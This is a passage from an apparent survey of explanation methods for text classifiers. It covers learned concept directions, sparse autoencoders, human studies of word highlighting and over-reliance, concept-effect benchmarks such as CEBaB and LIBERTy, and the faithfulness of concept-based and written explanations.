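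The shared direction may still be important for the model's answer despite the large remainder, since much of an activation may have no effect on a given task. Researchers can also overestimate a direction's importance, because a model may not use information that they can easily read from its activations.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied where two small Qwen models keep sentiment. They found directions for eight emotions, including joy and anger, and trained a simple classifier to predict the sentiment of tweets from these directions alone. It was right 89% of the time for one model and 91% for the other. They then removed the emotion directions from one layer, scaling the change to be no larger than the change from removing random directions. This lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than the random removal did.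 On SST-2's film reviews, the extra loss was below 0.7 points for both models and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

These effects are much smaller than those in Pythia, but the tests also differed. Khan and colleagues made a small change to one layer, while Tigges and colleagues removed their direction completely from every layer. Khan and colleagues derived their emotion directions from labelled emotional texts, whereas Tigges and colleagues used DAS to select a direction for its effect on the answer. Completely removing the emotion directions from the one layer lowered performance on tweets by more than 9 points, but it also changed the activations far more than the random removal did.

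### ClassifSAE: highlighting the words behind a concept

Tigges and colleagues knew in advance that they were looking for sentiment. A sparse autoencoder can find directions that nobody has specified. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a long list of features z, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

In the version described here, σ keeps the ten largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is a direction, so ĥ combines at most ten directions plus a constant vector. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one often corresponds to something people can recognise.

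*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to language models used as classifiers. Its version, ClassifSAE, trains on one activation per text, taken at a position where the model has gathered information about the whole text. In a model like GPT-2, this is the token just before the answer.

ClassifSAE adds two training goals. A simple classifier has to reproduce the language model's answer from a small subset of the features, which pushes the features relevant to the task into that subset. A penalty also discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of the texts. The researchers treat the features in the subset as concepts, and GPT-4 suggests keywords for each after reading the 20 texts that activate it most.

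Le Bail and colleagues connect a concept to the words of a text by using Integrated Gradients to explain the concept's value z_j instead of the class score. This produces a separate highlight for each active concept.

Le Bail and colleagues demonstrate this on a news story that a Pythia model misclassified. The story reports that Lithuania beat the United States at Olympic basketball, so the correct category was "Sports", but the model classified it as "World". Three concepts were active, two associated with sports and one with world events. The text highlighted for the world events concept was "(AFP) AFP", the tag of the news agency Agence France-Presse, which probably appears often in world news. They conclude that this concept's high value led to the wrong answer.

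An ordinary highlight of the "World" score might also have coloured the tag. The concepts also show that the model had detected sports, and that the tag affected the answer through a feature associated with world news. A developer can test this by setting the third concept to zero and checking whether the answer changes to "Sports". However, the label "world events" may not fully describe the concept. A news-agency tag activated it strongly in a basketball report, so it may partly respond to the format of agency reports.

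Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with four other ways of finding concepts, using seven language models and four datasets. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits activations into statistically independent parts. ConceptSHAP looks for directions that are enough to recover the model's predictions, and HI-Concept also rewards directions whose removal changes the prediction. The last was an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The table gives the range over the seven models, after averaging over the datasets:

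| Method | Same prediction from the reconstructed activation | Predictions changed by removing an active concept | Similarity of texts sharing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 94–100% | 2–4% | 0.01–0.06 |
| ConceptSHAP | 89–98% | 1–7% | 0.19–0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 98–100% | 7–34% | 0.06–0.20 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 89–98% | 2–16% | 0.06–0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 96–98% | 10–18% | 0.35–0.47 |

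The last column shows the similarity of the texts that activate a concept, measured by a separate language model and adjusted for how similar texts in that dataset are in general. ClassifSAE scored highest for six of the seven models, and ConceptSHAP was slightly ahead for Llama. HI-Concept's concepts usually had more influence on predictions, but the texts that activated them were less similar to each other. ClassifSAE also trained faster, taking 14 minutes for Llama on the news dataset, compared with 84 for HI-Concept.

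The results on IMDb film reviews were weaker than these averages. The unadjusted similarity was between 0.29 and 0.31 for every method and model, so the measure barely distinguished ClassifSAE from the other methods. The influence of ClassifSAE's concepts also varied by model. Removing an active concept changed 22% of Llama's predictions but only 2% of those made by GPT-J, an older model.

The similarity measure may suit news better than reviews. Stories about basketball share a topic, but two reviews can make the same complaint about very different films, so a useful concept could get a low score. The keywords and examples could help a person judge whether a concept is useful, but Le Bail and colleagues illustrate their concepts with news stories and tweets rather than reviews, so it is unclear whether ClassifSAE would put "we never feel anything for these characters" and "the leads left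 me cold" under one concept.

The highlights for each concept also inherit the problems of Integrated Gradients. Le Bail and colleagues describe gradient methods as noisy and note that few tools trace a concept both back to the input and forward to the answer. In their main comparison, they extracted concepts from one late layer, so they may have missed concepts that the model forms earlier and merges into its answer.

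## What readers take from highlighted words

A highlight can be faithful to the model and still do little to help readers understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates two requirements: the scores must reflect the model, and readers must understand the model more accurately as a result. The second requirement depends on the readers, so researchers have to test it with people.

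### Predicting the model's output

One way to measure how well people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output. In a forward simulation test, they study examples of the model's behaviour and then predict its output for new inputs. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see a text and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version of the text. If an explanation conveys how the model works, people should predict better with it.

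Such tests are easy to design badly. LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees the explanation of a text can read the answer from it. People can also score well by giving the correct label every time, because most models are usually right.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted how a neural network would classify the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews. Others predicted whether a network would say that a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on a table of personal details. The forward test had four steps:

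1. Study 16 examples with their correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The result is the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. The counterfactual test also compared accuracy before and after people saw explanations of the original inputs. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, and half of the alterations changed its prediction, so guessing the correct label didn't help.

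Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. Two were LIME and Anchors. A "decision boundary" explanation showed a series of word changes that led to a different prediction. The prototype method used a separate classifier that justified each prediction with a similar known example. The fifth kind combined the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

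| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

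The first two columns group the responses by type of data, and the last two group them by type of test. Only two results, LIME on the income table and prototypes in the counterfactual tests, are clearly above zero. Even if no explanation helped, about one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to look this clear by chance. On film reviews, LIME improved accuracy by only one point from about 63%, but the intervals are wide. Its true effect there could be anywhere from a loss of eight points to a gain of ten, so the study doesn't prove that LIME is useless on reviews.

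A list of word scores can help readers predict how a model will classify an altered sentence when the words that drove the original prediction are still there. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive scores to "funny" and "moment" and a score of −0.23 to "sucks". The altered sentence, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", kept the positive words, so a reader could infer that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. Five of six people who saw the LIME or prototype explanation got this right, compared with three of six before seeing it.

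The model also classified the other sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. Its prediction became negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had scored all three original words, but each score was below 0.04 in absolute value, and its formula gave 0.91 even without them, so these numbers gave readers no reason to expect the prediction to change. The scores described what the original words added to the sentence, but the correct answer depended on how the model would treat "devoid", which wasn't in the original sentence. After people saw explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

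Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78, though it barely improved accuracy. Across all explanations of reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Ratings and accuracy may be weakly related, but asking people whether an explanation is good is a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

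Newer simulation tests often use a language model instead of people. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller language models would answer a question about a Wikipedia passage. They gave GPT-5-mini each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of that answer. Naming the most influential word changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and 0.6 percentage points, while naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. Naming up to three words hardly helped either.

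The models' own step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy even more, by 18 to 24 points. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by about 18. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. Information about the passage may also explain some of the benefit of naming a whole sentence.

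It's also unclear how well these results apply to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used in such tests can bypass the explanations. A capable model could, for example, answer the question itself and assume the other model would do the same.

### Misreading the colours

Darker highlighting means that a word mattered more to the classifier, but readers can misinterpret even this. In the first experiment of *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 50 online workers each saw 150 short review sentences with the words coloured in shades of red. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to a sentiment model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the colours at random, so only the colour should have affected the ratings.

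Colour did have by far the strongest effect, but several other things also changed the ratings:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suspect that the initial rise came from the larger coloured area behind a longer word.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **The other colours.** A word seemed less important if other words in the sentence were darker, even if its own shade was the same.
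- **Order.** People gave higher ratings as the session went on.
- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.

The last effect suggests that people were partly judging which words would have mattered to them rather than to the classifier. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they saw no reason for it to be important. This is a problem for any highlight that is faithful but surprising, such as one that correctly colours the commas where Tigges and colleagues found stored sentiment.

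Word length also affected ratings in a German experiment on fact-checking and in a third experiment that used real Integrated Gradients scores. The other effects were less consistent. For instance, sentence length and order affected ratings again in the German experiment but not in the third.

The third experiment also tested two remedies. Each of 60 people saw 50 sentences per display. One display replaced the colours with a bar chart in which every word had a bar of the same width, which removed the effect of word length. The other kept the colours but used the first experiment's data to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened the overrated words and darkened the underrated ones. The adjusted colours removed the drift over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither display removed most of the other effects, including the tendency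 to judge a word against the darkest ones around it.

The follow-up study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), tested how the words on either side of a word affect how important it seems. In it, 100 people rated the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences, supposedly coloured by a fact-checking model. When the colours were random, a word's rating moved towards the level of its left neighbour if the two formed a phrase. In "New York", a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important than its shade indicated. Neighbours that weren't part of the same phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark word could make an unrelated word beside it seem less important.

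When the colours came from SHAP scores, neighbouring words still distorted the ratings, but the pattern differed. Within phrases, the influence now came from the word on the right, which could raise or lower the rating. A designer therefore can't correct for neighbours with one simple rule. Jacovi and colleagues question whether displays should keep showing importance word by word. They present their result as proof that the distortion can occur in a common setting, and advise testing for it before assuming it applies elsewhere.

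### What five medical experts preferred

Bar charts seem better for reading scores accurately, but people may not want them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort research articles by type of study, such as randomised trials and systematic reviews. Each expert labelled 200 articles with help from a highly accurate classifier, which showed its predicted class and probability. In most conditions, it also highlighted words in the abstract according to their attention weights, using background colour, darker text or a bar under each word.

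The experts found the highlights unhelpful. Average ratings reached only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and many were lower. For systematic reviews, background colour scored 2.58 and bars scored 1.75. The predicted probability, shown without an explanation, averaged above 4 for every type of article. Bars also caused the most frustration, scoring 49 on a 100-point scale, compared with 30 for background colour and 28 for plain text.

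The experts' ratings are opinions, and ratings in Hase and Bansal's study did not predict what people had learned. The experts may therefore have disliked the display that would have informed them best. They also saw only attention weights, which are a doubtful guide to what a model relied on, so their low ratings may be fair to attention but not to highlights in general. With only five participants, a few personal habits could have shaped the results. Still, the low ratings give some reason to doubt that specialists will welcome coloured words just because the words come from their own field.

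### Fake reviews

In a larger study, shoppers chose between highlights and written reasons. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They were suspicious of contradictions, excessive detail and repeated urging to buy. The researchers put these criteria into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified each review as real or fake and used them to explain its answer. A second prompt turned the result into a short explanation for shoppers.

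In one example, the reviewer describes a toy as a Christmas gift for a daughter and then as a birthday gift for a son. The written explanation is that this contradiction makes the story unbelievable. The competing explanation colours words in the review using scores from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the class score backwards through a network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it, until every token has a share. A reader could see "daughter" and "son" in colour and still not learn that the two descriptions conflict.

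The researchers showed both explanations side by side to 166 people, for six reviews each. Participants compared them on a scale from −2, much better highlights, to 2, much better written explanation:

| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

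The written explanations scored better on all six measures, and every difference was statistically significant. But these are not six independent results, because participants seem to have had one overall preference that influenced most of their answers. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and trust was almost as strongly correlated with both. Only mental effort was fairly distinct. In their comments, many participants called the highlights confusing or arbitrary. A few liked them for speed, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

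The comparison was also not "apples-to-apples", as Naveed and colleagues acknowledge. The written explanations were about ChatGPT's answers, while the highlights were about those of a different classifier. In the printed example, the highlighted review has lost its capitals and punctuation, which makes it harder to read. The second prompt asked ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation, so high scores for trust and persuasiveness partly show that it followed instructions. Naveed and colleagues also say that they measured perception rather than faithfulness, and they did not test whether the written reasons were the ones ChatGPT had used.

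They also concede that highlights suit tasks in which certain words mark the class, such as sentiment analysis. Real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so single words do little to distinguish them. This distinction is reasonable, and it means we can't assume their result holds for film reviews. But it doesn't establish that highlights work well for sentiment. Hase and Bansal tested LIME on that task and found no clear gain.

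### When the model is wrong

Trust and persuasiveness are good only if the model is right. ChatGPT classified every review in the fake-review study correctly, so participants never saw a convincing argument for a wrong answer. The study therefore could not measure over-reliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran such an experiment with LIME highlights. Participants judged the sentiment of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews and earned money for each correct answer. They had help from a classifier that was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some saw only the classifier's answer and confidence, and others also saw highlighted words. Each condition had roughly 100 participants.

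On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the classifier's answer and confidence they reached 89%, better than either the people or the classifier alone. Adding highlights for the predicted class gave 88%, which was not a significant change. The average barely moved because the highlights made people more likely to agree with the classifier whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong.

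On book reviews, however, people with highlights did 5% better than people who saw only the classifier's confidence when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who may then have learned to rely on it less. With 84% accuracy, the classifier got only 8 of the 50 reviews of each kind wrong, so a few unusual beer or book reviews could change the results on wrong advice.

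Part of the problem may be that a highlight usually explains only the predicted class. If a review starts with praise and ends with a complaint, and the classifier wrongly calls it positive, the highlight draws attention to the praise, and a hurried reader may never reach the complaint. In a pilot study on beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both classes in different colours reduced over-reliance. The researchers then tried an adaptive display that highlighted both classes only when the classifier was relatively unsure. People agreed with the classifier's uncertain answers less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Phrases one researcher selected by hand did not do significantly better than LIME's, which suggests that better scores alone would not solve the problem.

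People can also rely on a model too little. Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, in which people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. The people with the model's help would have done better by always agreeing with it. Highlights that make people agree with a model more often can therefore look very useful in a study with a strong model and harmful in a study with a weaker one, even if they don't help readers understand either model.

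Later evidence is mixed. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues that compared highlights with similar examples on a tabular task and a text task. Only the examples improved people's overall accuracy. People shown highlights did worse than the control group on the tabular task and slightly better on the text task. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which in-text highlights helped people judge whether an answer was correct, and other research in which non-experts were more prone to over-reliance.

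The disagreement may arise because explanations differ in how much they help people check advice. According to research cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), an explanation keeps people from blindly accepting wrong advice only if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. By that standard, colouring both "handsome" and "unfulfilling" in a short review could help by letting the reader weigh the two words quickly, whereas colouring only "handsome" makes the wrong answer easier to accept.

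Written explanations have the same problem, possibly in a stronger form. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which written arguments for a model's answer caused over-reliance, because people tended to believe plausible text without examining it closely. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) found no increase in over-reliance compared with no explanation in a fact-checking experiment. Its explanations picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they affected the verdict, which may have made flaws in the argument easier to notice. The paper warns that the same format could be highly persuasive if someone chose the evidence selectively.

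## Explanations that name concepts, and how faithful they are

Readers of a highlight have to work out for themselves what concept the coloured words represent, and they may name one that the classifier doesn't use. Researchers can instead start from a named concept, such as service quality in a restaurant review, and measure how much it affects the output. They can also build models that use concepts as an intermediate step in prediction, or ask a language model to write its reasons.

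### Changing only the service

The concept effect is the change in a model's output when one concept in the text changes and the rest stays the same. For a review x in which the concept C has the value c,

effect(x, c → c′) = f(x with C changed to c′) − f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities for all classes, so the effect is also a list, with one entry per class.

Measuring a concept's effect requires a second text that differs from the first only in that concept. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to write such texts, starting from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant website OpenTable and ending up with 15,089 texts. Each edit changed the review's description of the food, service, ambiance or noise to make it positive, negative or absent. Five people then labelled each aspect of every text and rated the text overall from one to five stars. For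 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the one the worker intended.

Abraham and colleagues illustrate the dataset with a simplified review:

| Text | What changed | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | nothing | 4 |
| Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | service is now positive | 5 |
| Excellent lobster and decor. | service is now unmentioned | 5 |
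| Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | noise is now negative | 3 |

Improving only the service raises the human rating by one star. To find the effect on a classifier, a researcher runs it on both texts and subtracts. Suppose it gives these probabilities:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude waiter | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
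| Friendly waiter | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Concept effect | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.30 | +0.50 |

The most probable rating rises from 4 to 5, and the average rating rises from 3.89 to 4.64.

This differs from a token score for "rude" because the concept effect covers the whole edit, which also replaced "but" with "and" because a friendly waiter no longer contrasts with excellent lobster. A concept effect can also cover something the reviewer didn't mention, such as noise. Adding a complaint about noise lowers the rating by one star.

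Averaging over many reviews shows whether a classifier weighs each aspect as people do. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for the human ratings and for a BERT classifier:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the aspects come in the same order in both. But BERT responds to service almost 50% more strongly than people do. A developer could act on this difference but would have trouble finding it from highlights of "rude", "slow" and "attentive" in separate reviews.

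### Estimating the effect without an edited review

Outside a benchmark, nobody has written the second review, so explanation methods have to estimate the effect. *Matching* uses another existing review that has the desired combination of aspects. For the lobster review, the match would praise the food, decor and service and not mention noise. The estimate is the classifier's output for the match minus its output for the original. The match may differ in many other ways, such as length or style.

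*Generated counterfactuals* come from a language model, which receives the review and an instruction to change what the review says about the service. The classifier then runs on the edited review.

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, works inside the classifier. It trains a simple linear model to separate the activations of texts that contain the concept from those of texts that don't. This gives a direction v_C, and the score for class k is

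TCAV_k = ∇f_k(a) · v_C

where a is the text's activation. If the gradient is (0.5, 0.25) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Like the plain gradient, TCAV returns zero where the class score is flat.

ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to score concepts instead of words. A concept gets a high score if adding it to a set of other concepts usually improves how well the set can recover the model's predictions.

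Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, with a simple matching method they had intended as a baseline. For each method, they measured how far its estimated effects were from those they found by running BERT on the edited reviews. Most methods did not beat the baseline. One method, which removes a concept from the activations, did as well as the baseline at estimating the direction of the effects, but not their size.

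The comparison somewhat favored matching, which was given the predicted labels of all four aspects and the change to estimate. TCAV and ConceptSHAP were given neither, so they could not distinguish between changing "rude" to "friendly" and only removing the complaint. Even so, a developer who wanted to know the effect of service on BERT would have gotten a better estimate by looking up another review than by using most of the purpose-built methods.

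### LIBERTy: a harder benchmark

Human editors are expensive, and their edits show what people think a changed review would look like. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced them with an explicit model of how each text comes about. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts the risk of workplace violence; medical forum posts, from which it predicts a disease; and personal statements by job applicants, from which it predicts the applicant's quality. The procedure for a pair of texts is:

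1. Draw a diagram of which concepts influence which others, with a formula for each influence.
2. Sample a value for every concept, including some random noise.
3. Have GPT-4o write a text from these values, a short description of the author and a template taken from real texts.
4. Change one concept, keep the noise the same, and recalculate every concept that depends on it.
5. Have GPT-4o write the new text with the same author description and template.

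GPT-4o always chose its most probable next token, so chance differences in wording could not affect the result.

Step 4 makes this a different kind of concept effect from the one in the lobster example. In the applicant data, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore change the education too, and the measured effect reflects both changes.

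Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. They had trained three of the models on the data, while the other two, Llama and GPT-4o, worked from instructions alone. They report an error and an ordering score. The error is the average of three distances between the true and estimated effects, one based on direction, one on size, and one on both. The ordering score measures how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two concept changes on each class. Suppose improving the service raises the five-star probability by 0.50 and improving the decor raises it by 0.20. Estimates of 0.30 and 0.25 get the sizes wrong but the order right. Random guesses would get the order right about half the time.

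The table shows the averages over models and datasets for seven of the methods:

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Ordering score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, probabilities predicted for each concept | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, values predicted for each concept | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
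| Matching, encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

An encoder is a network that turns a text into a vector. Matching with an encoder picks the candidate whose vector is most similar. The best version used an encoder trained to predict the same label as the models under study. It did especially well on DeBERTa, itself an encoder trained on that task, with an error of 0.16, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. Matching may work best when the matching encoder and the explained model have learned similar things, which is a reason for caution with a commercial language model.

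The eighth method combined ConceptSHAP with TCAV, and Toker and colleagues tested it only on ranking concepts across a whole dataset. For DeBERTa on the disease data, the three most influential symptoms were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. The best matching method found all three, while ConceptSHAP's top three included only one of them, dizziness.

Generated counterfactuals had an ordering score no better than guessing, although earlier work had found that they beat matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark defines the right answer. On CEBaB, the reference texts are small edits by people, and a language model given the same task makes similar edits, especially in short and simple reviews. A good result there therefore partly reflects the model's ability to imitate human edits. In LIBERTy, the reference text follows from the diagram.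 The language model isn't given this diagram, so it has to predict what else should change without it. Matching retrieves texts produced by the same process as the reference text, so they already contain the usual links between concepts.

That reason is plausible, but the benchmarks differ in other ways too. LIBERTy's texts are synthetic and average over 300 words, so they may be harder to edit consistently. Despite the reversal, generated counterfactuals may still answer some questions well. Someone checking whether an applicant's stated gender affects a hiring model's output may want to change only the gender, as a careful edit would. But if the question is how the model would have treated the applicant had she been born a man, her education and career may need to change as well. "The effect of gender" can mean either, so an explanation that names the concept still has to specify the change.

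### Models that predict through concepts

If a model computes its answer from concepts, we don't need to estimate their effects from outside. A concept bottleneck model first turns the text into a short list of concept values, then predicts the class from those values alone, often with a weighted sum. In the original version, people had to label the concepts in the training data.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, removed the need for labels. Their model, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts while it learns to classify. RoBERTa turns each token into a vector, and the concepts compete for each token, so that most tokens end up with only a few concepts. If A_mi is the attention that concept m gives to token i, then

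t_m = Σ_i A_mi

ŷ_k = Σ_m W_mk t_m

where t_m is the total for concept m, W_mk is its weight for class k, and ŷ_k is the logit. Suppose a review has a total of 2 for a concept that people would call "rude staff" and 0.5 for "good food", with weights of 1.5 and −1 for the class "negative". These concepts contribute 3 and −0.5 to the logit. The contributions of all 20 concepts add up exactly to the logit, with no baseline to choose.

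Nothing so far makes the concepts understandable, so ECO-Concept adds a test during training. GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a concept is strong and describes what they have in common. A smaller model then uses only that description to mark the matching words in new texts. If its marks differ from the concept's attention, the training procedure adjusts the concept, which favors concepts that a short description can capture.

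The restriction did not reduce accuracy. ECO-Concept matched an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on four of seven datasets, including IMDb's film reviews (93.7%), and was slightly better on the other three, including CEBaB (69.7% against 68.2%).

People also found ECO-Concept's concepts easier to recognise than those of three other methods. In one test, they saw four examples, three of which shared a concept, and had to pick out the fourth. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On IMDb reviews, people were right 90% of the time with ECO-Concept and 63% with ConceptSHAP. In another test, they predicted the model's output, and explanations raised their accuracy from 81% to 98% on beer reviews and from 71% to 87% on news stories.

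Those gains are much larger than the ones Hase and Bansal found for LIME, but the prediction test was also easier. Participants saw an explanation of the same output they were predicting, so the explanation could reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal's tests prevented this. On the beer reviews, two of the competing methods also reached at least 95%. The result shows that people can infer a class from the concepts, but it doesn't show that they could predict how the model would treat a new review.

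Sun and colleagues also used a language model to check how many of the concepts had a clear meaning. On IMDb, 13 of the 20 (65%) did. The others can still contribute to the logit, so part of an exact calculation may have no understandable name.

Like ClassifSAE, ECO-Concept shows its concepts as highlighted text. The coloured words are evidence for one named concept rather than an explanation of the whole prediction, and the concept's weight links it to the class. "Rude" and "ignored us" could appear in the same colour under "rude staff", so the reader can see what the words have in common. But the model assigns concepts to token vectors that already contain information from the rest of the sentence, so a coloured word may not be the source of the information, as with the commas that store sentiment.

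### Three kinds of attribution in one model

RoBERTa is small, and classifying reviews is a narrow task. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs reported building the same idea into a general language model, Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. Its concepts come from a library of 33,732 that the company made by having a language model tag millions of documents and then grouping similar tags. A concept module sits just before the output layer, so the logit of any output token y splits into

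logit(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts do not account for. Anyone can weaken a concept and see how the text changes.

For each piece of output, Steerling-8B reports which input tokens mattered, which concepts mattered, and which training texts are most similar. For the input tokens, it uses occlusion with a mask token, which suits it better than most models because it learned to write by filling in masked text. The training texts are weaker evidence. They are close to the output in the model's own representation, but Madsen and colleagues stress that this similarity doesn't show that they caused it.

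Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The gap could be due to the concepts, the smaller amount of training, or both. In smaller experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept module reduced performance by the same small amount at every scale.

An exact split of the logit still doesn't guarantee a true explanation. Madsen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *causal* faithfulness if the score correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the concept's value in the model, and *semantic* faithfulness if the name correctly describes what the value represents. A concept named "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender, a fault known as concept leakage. Its score would then be right, but its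 name would be incomplete. A reader who saw "sports" among the reasons for rejecting a job applicant would not suspect gender bias.

Their study with people suggests how often names have clear support. They drew up a list of typical words for each of 100 concepts, ranking each word w by how much more often it appears in texts with concept c than in texts generally:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Nine people tried to name the concept behind such lists. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and a borderline one in 27%, while in 17% the words seemed incoherent. When people later compared possible names for some of the lists, the library's names scored about as well as human-written ones, or better. The library's names are therefore reasonable summaries when the words have something in common. But the study tested the library that supervised the model, so it can't rule out leakage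 in the model's own concept values.

### Reasons in the model's own words

A language model can state an abstract reason, such as that the characters leave the audience cold, without needing a list of concepts or a special design. Shoppers in the fake-review study preferred such explanations to highlights, but that doesn't make them faithful.

The model produces such an explanation as it produces any other text, by predicting likely words. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model has no access to information about how it reached its answer while writing an explanation, which makes genuine introspection unlikely. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the explanation may describe a decision that the model would not have made without the request.

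Researchers can test highlighted words by deleting them from the input, but a written explanation isn't part of the input, so it needs other tests. A common one inserts a word into the text. If adding "overpriced" turns a positive prediction negative, a faithful explanation should mention the price. Sun's thesis on varied explanations describes the objection that passing this test may only show that the model is consistent with itself. The model could mention "overpriced" in its explanation because it is an obvious complaint, whatever computation had produced the answer. The thesis also reports that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness for step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably improve its results on the others.

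Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, applied the same idea to whole concepts. They asked language models multiple-choice questions, used GPT-4o to change or remove one concept at a time, and measured how far the distribution of answers moved:

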